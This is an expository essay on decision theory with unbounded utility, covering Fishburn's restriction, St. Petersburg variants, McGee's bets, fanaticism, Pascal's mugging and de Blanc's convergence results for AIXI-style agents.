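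In their example, Lin values money in proportion to its amount and holds ticket A for the St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus ticket B, for the same game played with a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The round trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. At the stranger's door she learns that B has won $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 now on offer, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the trade whatever B had won, so she would have done better to commit to it without learning the result.

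People who violate the finite principle get into the same kind of trouble, and this is one of the main arguments for that principle. Russell and Isaacs therefore blame the trouble on preferences like Lin's. They show that, for preferences over all lotteries with countably many outcomes, the countable principle rules out any infinite sequence in which each lottery is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. Unbounded utility always produces such a sequence, but infinite value, surprisingly, does not have to. For example, a person may care more about any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, than about a certain trip to the park.

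Russell and Isaacs are somewhat uneasy about the result. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee's complaint that, if utility is bounded, a thousand years of happiness starting at some future date would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. They find that preference weird and say they are not sure what to think.

Fishburn's restriction offers another way out, since it excludes both of Goodsell's options and both of Lin's tickets. It also makes the Countable Sure-Thing Principle true of everything that remains. If A has finite expected utility and exactly one of the events E_1, E_2, E_3 and so on will occur, then with countably additive probabilities

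EU(A) = P(E_1) × EU(A given E_1) + P(E_2) × EU(A given E_2) + ...

and the same holds for B. Both sums are finite and do not depend on the order of the terms. If every term for A is at least as large as the matching term for B, the total for A is at least as large, and a single larger term makes it strictly larger. So someone with unbounded utility can obey the principle throughout the domain. The argument of Russell and Isaacs does not rule this out, because it assumes that the person ranks every countable lottery. The restriction thus preserves a principle about learning as well as preventing a contradiction among the axioms.

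The restricted set of lotteries does not include every plan a person could make. Suppose a person will learn which E_n has occurred, where E_n has probability 1/2^n, and will then choose between 2^n units and 2^n + 1 units. Each choice is easy, since both outcomes are certain. But the plan of always taking more is the sweetened St. Petersburg lottery, and the plan of always taking less is the original, so the theory cannot rank the plans in advance. Admitting every option that one can build this way would restore closure under countable mixtures, and utility would again have to be bounded.

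Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and all the lotteries, but gives up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The resulting theory, which also appeared in *Noûs* as *Decision theory unbound* (2024), ranks all options and satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. Goodsell proves that these requirements are consistent. The proof is easiest to follow for a version that does not require completeness. This version truncates every lottery as Wakker does, at a level t from above and at −t from below, so that each has a finite expected utility. One lottery is at least as good as another if its truncated expected utility is at least as high for every large enough t. The two toss options are then equally good, and the sweetened St. Petersburg lottery ranks above the original.

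Goodsell's ranking departs from expected utility where Fishburn's theory does not. A lottery that pays n with probability 1/2^n, for each positive integer n, has an expected utility of 2, so for Fishburn it is exactly as good as 2 units for certain. Under Goodsell's ranking it is worse than 2, because cutting it off at any level leaves it worth slightly less than 2, but it is better than any smaller certain amount. The full theory leaves open whether such a lottery is worth its expected utility. Goodsell thinks this is right, because the natural argument for adding up infinitely many contributions at once is the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. One therefore has to choose between ranking every lottery and keeping both expected utility and the principle for a smaller set.

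Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Preference for equivalent random variables*, show that unbounded utility also creates a conflict between dominance and the assumption that options with the same prizes at the same odds are equally good. The conflict arises if gaining one option and giving up an equally good one always leaves a person indifferent.

### McGee's series of bets

In 1999 McGee described a series of bets that causes trouble even though each bet is a simple lottery. Let E_1, E_2, E_3 and so on be exclusive events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Bet n loses 3^n units of utility if E_n occurs, wins 2.5 × 3^n if E_(n+1) occurs, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected utility is

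−3^n/2^n + 2.5 × 3^n/2^(n+1) = 0.25 × (3/2)^n

which is positive for every n. Now suppose a person takes all the bets. If E_1 occurs, they lose 3 on the first bet and win nothing. If E_2 occurs, they win 7.5 on the first bet and lose 9 on the second. If E_3 occurs, they win 22.5 on the second and lose 27 on the third. In every case the loss is larger than the win.

With these numbers, the finite-expectation restriction excludes the complete package, because the losses grow so quickly that its expected utility is minus infinity. But that depends on the numbers. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a coin-toss version in which a person who takes all the bets always loses exactly $1. The first bet wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1. The second loses $4 if it comes on toss 1 and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses $10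 if it comes on toss 2 and wins $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on, with each loss $1 more than the win it cancels. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the bets are worth $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which adds up to $2. Yet together they amount to a certain loss of $1, which no sensible domain leaves out.

Arntzenius and colleagues call restricting the scope of decision theory a "craven line of retreat", and Fishburn's restriction would not avoid the problem in this example anyway. They propose choosing among whole packages of bets, because a package can be unfavourable even when every bet in it is favourable. In their illustration, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others,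 but taking them all leaves her much worse off than taking none.

Fishburn's theory can adopt this solution without change. In the coin version, the first N bets together are worth 2 − 1/2^N dollars, so each further bet improves the package, but the complete series is worse than no bets. There is no best package, and the person should take a large finite number of bets. Some infinite packages, such as all the odd-numbered bets, have no defined expected value, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept leaving them unranked.

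The case is harder when the bets arrive one at a time. Each new bet raises the expected utility of what the person already holds, so they accept it. Arntzenius and colleagues say that someone who can irrevocably commit to stopping after a certain number of bets should do so. They say that someone who cannot, and whose present choice has no influence on later ones, will accept every bet and lose without having chosen irrationally. Discussing a related game, Russell and Isaacs object that this kind of defence, if it works, also excuses people who violate the sure-thing principle in finite cases.

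Arntzenius and colleagues think unbounded utility has little to do with the trouble. They split each bet into many small ones, each risking $1, and offer each small bet to a different person. Even people with bounded utility accept, and the group as a whole is certain to lose money.

For a single person, though, bounding utility does help. In the coin version, if any toss lands tails, only finitely many bets affect what the person ends up with. If utility is bounded, the expected utility of holding the first N bets must then approach that of holding them all as N grows. A series in which every bet is an improvement therefore cannot end in a certain loss. Finite expected utility for each package does not guarantee this, as the approach to $2 followed by a loss of $1 shows. Bounded utility would not solve Eve's problem, because she is penalised only if she takes infinitely many pieces.

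## What the restriction does about fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The bets in McGee's series cause trouble only when somebody takes infinitely many of them, whereas fanaticism can arise with a single bet that has two possible outcomes. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, a bet with that probability of some large enough finite good is better than the sure good. Fishburn's domain always contains bets with two outcomes, so anyone who satisfies his axioms and whose utility has no upper bound is a fanatic in this sense.

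### Why fanaticism survives

Set the zero of the utility scale at some baseline outcome, such as getting nothing. Let x be any good outcome and e any probability above zero. Because utility has no upper bound, some outcome y has a utility greater than u(x)/e. A lottery that gives y with probability e, and otherwise the baseline, has expected utility

e × u(y) > e × u(x)/e = u(x)

and is therefore better than x for certain. If x is worth 100 units and e is one in a trillion, any y worth more than 10^14 will do. The lottery is simple and its expected utility is finite, so the finite-expectation restriction has no bearing on it.

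Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give essentially this proof, calling fanaticism "recklessness". They note that the converse also holds. Suppose utility has an upper bound and x is worth more than half of it. A one-quarter chance of any outcome is then worth at most a quarter of the bound, which is less than x. So a person who maximizes expected utility over simple lotteries is a fanatic exactly when their utility has no upper bound, whatever else the domain contains. Excluding more lotteries would help avoid fanaticism only if some of them were simple, but the theorems of Fishburn and Wakker both require preferences over all simple lotteries.

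The Archimedean axiom limits what a person will risk for a given prize, but it does not forbid fanaticism. For a fixed prize y, a chance of y smaller than u(x)/u(y) is worth less than x. The fanatic avoids this limit by moving to a larger prize whenever the probability falls.

Leaving out lotteries is not enough if one outcome, such as an eternal happy life, is better than every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic about years of life must then prefer any chance of eternal life, however small, to any finite number of years for certain, because the same chance of some long finite life would already be better than those years, and eternal life is better still. This preference violates the Archimedean axiom. So if utility grows without limit in years of life, the theory can keep Fishburn's axioms only by also leaving out any eternal life that is better than all finite ones.

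The game theorist Robert Aumann raised fanaticism as an objection in an April 1977 comment, *The St. Petersburg Paradox: A Discussion of Some Recent Comments*. As Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, if utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for a gamble that gives the prize with that probability and otherwise a bad outcome, such as immediate death. Aumann found this very unreasonable and concluded that utility should be bounded. The argument uses only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so Fishburn's 1976 defence does not answer it.

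Lehmann replies differently, by giving a long and happy life infinite utility. If nothing is better than such a life, no prize could tempt anyone to gamble it. But a patient with weeks to live would then have to accept surgery with any chance of success above zero, even one in a trillion, although failure means dying on the operating table. Lehmann thinks this preference is not irrational, and gives up the Archimedean axiom and part of independence to allow for it.

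### A stranger with one offer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described Pascal's mugging in 2009. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a vast benefit in return. Suppose that handing over the wallet costs 5 units of utility, and that its owner gives a probability of 10^−20 to receiving 10^30 units. Paying then changes the owner's expected utility by

10^−20 × 10^30 − 5 = 10^10 − 5

which is almost ten billion units. Both options are in Fishburn's domain, and the owner should pay. Refusing would be right only if the probability were below 5 × 10^−30.

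Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, replaces the promise with a threat to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions of people. At a probability of one in a billion, the threat is as bad in expectation as several certain deaths, which is far worse than losing a wallet. If someone thinks one in a billion is too high, the mugger can make a worse threat.

Risk aversion does not solve the problem either. Beckstead and Thomas consider the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, in which a person transforms the probabilities before weighting utilities by them. If the wallet's owner squares the probability of the prize, 10^−20 becomes 10^−40, and the promise of 10^30 units is worth almost nothing. But the stranger can then promise 10^41 units instead, which are worth 10 units even after the squaring.

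Jeffrey's reply to the St. Petersburg game depended on the assumption that a promise's credibility falls at least in proportion to its size. If the same assumption kept the expected value of each offer below 5 units, the owner could refuse every offer, but the finite-expectation restriction does not justify that assumption.

### Endless hypotheses

Pascal's mugging takes another form when the victim considers infinitely many possible consequences of paying. Suppose the nth consequence has probability 1/2^n and utility 3^n. It contributes (3/2)^n to expected utility, so the contributions grow and their sum is infinite. If refusing has a similar list of possible consequences, neither option is in Fishburn's domain and the theory does not rank them.

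If the person stops after a large number of hypotheses, N, both options are back in the domain, but the choice between them then depends almost entirely on the arbitrary stopping point. The first N hypotheses contribute 3 × ((3/2)^N − 1) in total, and about 98% of this comes from the ten least probable ones.

Such lists come up naturally if a person judges hypotheses by their simplicity. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an online note, gives an example in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the computer program that describes it. One such program reproduces everything a person has observed so far and then runs some valuable process f(m) times, where m is a number written into the program. Writing m takes about log₂ m bits, so the probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, but f can grow enormously fast. In the note's example, f(3) is a tower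 of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that this problem is general for agents who take every computable hypothesis seriously. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as an unknown function that turns one whole number into another, and makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the finitely many observations made so far.
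- The probability of each of these functions is at least some positive floor, which a computer could calculate from the position of the function's program in a standard list.
- The agent's utility depends on the output, and its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried does not converge. So a computable utility function has convergent expectations exactly when it is bounded.

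The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the input in question. B is uncomputable and exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis that fits all the observations and under which the utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. The hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound, so it cannot shrink fast enough to compensate. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, so the expected utility sum cannot converge.

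De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal AI system. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations. If a computer can find sequences with guaranteed utility above any given level, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The finite-expectation restriction would therefore exclude every policy open to such an agent.

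De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy, but lists others. Utility might depend on something other than observations, since people care about their families and not just about seeing them, or the utility function might be uncomputable. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, which seems the most natural option for a defender of Fishburn. But it is hard to say which computable hypotheses should get zero probability, and to give a better reason than that they make the sum diverge.

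More recent work on AIXI bounds utility instead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows general utility functions but requires them to be continuous, so that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, continuity means that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. Every continuous function on infinite histories written in a finite alphabet is bounded. Without continuity, an agent may face a choice in which it should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step.

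### Recklessness or timidity

Whether fanaticism counts against unbounded utility depends on how bad the alternatives are. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile. But after 50,000 exchanges, the person has a less than one in 10^21 chance of living another 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

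Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory is at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, the first ticket is worth trading for the last. On a timid theory, some exchange along the way is not worth making, however many years the devil adds. On a non-transitive theory, every exchange is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first. If a large enough payoff can always make up for a small loss of probability, a finite series of worthwhile exchanges leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and transitivity then makes the theory reckless. Fishburn's ordering axiom includes transitivity, so his theory is reckless if utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. When utility is proportional to years of life, each exchange multiplies expected utility by 9.99.

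Beckstead and Thomas find both options troubling. One of their arguments against recklessness uses a lottery with prizes x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, chosen so that a 1/2^n chance of x_n is always better than getting the previous prize for certain. The lottery that gives each x_n with probability 1/2^n is then better than each of its prizes. This violates the principle that one option is better than another if it is better than everything the other could yield, because the lottery is not better than itself. The argument does not assume expected utility theory, so it applies to every kind of fanatic.

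Fishburn's restriction blocks this argument, because the lottery has infinite expected utility. It also blocks an argument that Barrett presents in *In Defence of Moderation* as a deep theoretical problem for fanatics, in which a donor must choose between a malaria charity and a St. Petersburg lottery whose prizes are happy lives. The restriction thus makes fanaticism easier to defend, because the main remaining objection is that its verdicts seem wrong. Some fanatics distrust intuitions about tiny probabilities, but Barrett replies that anti-fanatical convictions grow stronger on reflection.

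Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the verdicts. In his main case, a donor with $2,000 can give it to a malaria charity that prevents a young child's death for about every $3,710 it receives. The alternative is speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of leading to an enormous number of blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that the donor should fund the research if the number is large enough, because rejecting fanaticism has four costs:

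- One must reject either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability against value.
- One's judgements must either be inconsistent across pairs of lotteries with the same structure or depend absurdly on small differences in probability.
- One's practical judgements must depend on beliefs about distant events that nobody can affect.
- One may have to accept judgements that one knows one would reject after learning more.

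The last of these is not a problem for someone who maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function. They obey the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, so if they would prefer an option no matter what they learned, they already prefer it.

Jeffrey Russell, who co-wrote *Infinite Prospects*, criticized arguments for fanaticism in a 2021 working paper that Goodsell quotes. Some of these arguments use sweeping principles about what is good for each person, such as the principle that two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chances of the same levels of welfare under both. Goodsell proves that this principle conflicts with very weak principles of decision theory when there are infinitely many possible people. A fanatic can adopt a limited version of the principle instead, but Russell finds that arguments from limited principles "don't have nearly the same immediate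 grip". The same complaint would apply to anyone who used Fishburn's axioms, which hold only on a restricted domain, to argue that utility ought to be unbounded. It would not apply to Fishburn's own claim, which was only that the axioms permit unbounded utility.

### What a ceiling costs

Goodsell gives a case against bounded utility that goes back to McGee and the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose the utility of happy lives has a ceiling, and n happy lives come very close to it. The world contains one person if a fair coin lands heads and 100n people if it lands tails, in which case all but n of them will die painlessly as babies unless somebody saves them. One can either give the single person a chocolate bar on heads or save all the babies on tails.

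| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy life and a chocolate bar | n happy lives |
| No chocolate | One happy life | 100n happy lives |

Suppose the chocolate bar adds 1 unit of utility. Since saving n lives already brings utility close to the ceiling, saving the other 99n adds less than 1 unit. The chances are equal, so a person who maximizes expected utility chooses the chocolate. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous.

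A higher ceiling only moves the problem to larger numbers. Suppose m happy lives have a utility of m/(m + 10^10), which never reaches 1, and a chocolate bar adds a millionth as much utility as the first life. If n is 10^27, saving the other 99n people is worth about a tenth of a chocolate bar. A defender of the ceiling can reply that nobody will ever face numbers like these, but the fanatic can say the same about most of the prizes that make fanaticism look absurd.

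Beckstead and Thomas add that the value of helping people on Earth would depend on how many good lives there are in remote galaxies. If those lives already bring the world close to the ceiling, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty has almost no value. A ceiling also doesn't stop improbable hypotheses from determining what to do. In another of their cases, the citizens of a utopia have good evidence that past generations also lived well, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If past generations did live well, the world is near the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. The citizens may therefore have to choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, over one that helps everyone if it is not.

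A ceiling may also fail to protect someone who is unsure whether value has one. On one popular approach, a person averages an option's value across moral theories, weighted by each theory's probability. If the theories share a common scale, a theory with unbounded value then dominates the average even at a probability of 1%. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a person who applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty in this way must be reckless if they give recklessness any credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, also finds that the approach inherits fanaticism from expected value theory.

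### Changing the probabilities instead

Other philosophers limit fanaticism by setting some small probabilities to zero. The obvious method is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, but the result then depends on how one describes the outcomes. In Smith's example, drilling into a wall has a one in 20,000 chance of releasing blue asbestos and the same chance of releasing brown asbestos. With a threshold of one in 15,000, someone who lists the two kinds separately may ignore both, but someone who lists them together as asbestos must consider the risk, because the combined probability is above the threshold.

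In *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024), Frank Hong instead lets knowledge guide action, and holds that people know a good deal about what will happen. Goodsell explains that if a player of the St. Petersburg game knows the coin will not land heads 100 times in a row, every prize above 2^100 has probability zero, and the game is worth about 100 units. Someone who knows that the stranger is lying can likewise keep the wallet, even if utility is unbounded. Fishburn's restriction removes the St. Petersburg game from the domain but leaves the stranger's offer as attractive as before.

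Goodsell attributes the same idea to Smith, but Smith's published theory lets people ignore outcomes because they are abnormal. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as a fatal accident on a short drive would. The stranger's nuclear strike would need one too, so the wallet's owner may ignore it. A particular ticket winning a fair draw would not, since some ticket has to win, so the theory doesn't let people ignore that outcome. Smith regards this as an advantage, because nobody should ignore the risk to an innocent person who will die if a particular ticket comes up, however many tickets there are.

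Smith's theory also remains fanatical about fair draws. It favours paying 5 units for one of 10^20 tickets in a draw for a prize of 10^30. The St. Petersburg game likewise keeps its infinite expected utility, because a run of 100 heads is as normal as any other sequence of 100 tosses. Abnormality also does not add up as probability does. If a roof stands only while all of its 20 supports hold, and the failure of each would be abnormal, then a collapse is abnormal too, even if it is fairly probable. Smith leaves this problem open. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three further objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson and suggests ways to modify the theory.

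Goodsell's own objection to Hong and Smith concerns a dart thrown at a board. If the dart has probability 1 of landing on one of finitely many points, a person should be willing to bet everything they have against a chocolate bar that it will miss all the other points, which is absurd. If it doesn't, the board contains infinitely many separate regions, each with a positive probability of being hit. A gamble that pays 1/p units of utility when the dart lands in a region of probability p gains 1 unit of expected utility from every region, so its expected utility is infinite. Expectations can therefore be infinite even when one ignores what one knows will not happen, and someone who adopts Hong's proposal and keeps utility unbounded still needs a reason to leave the dart gamble out of the domain.
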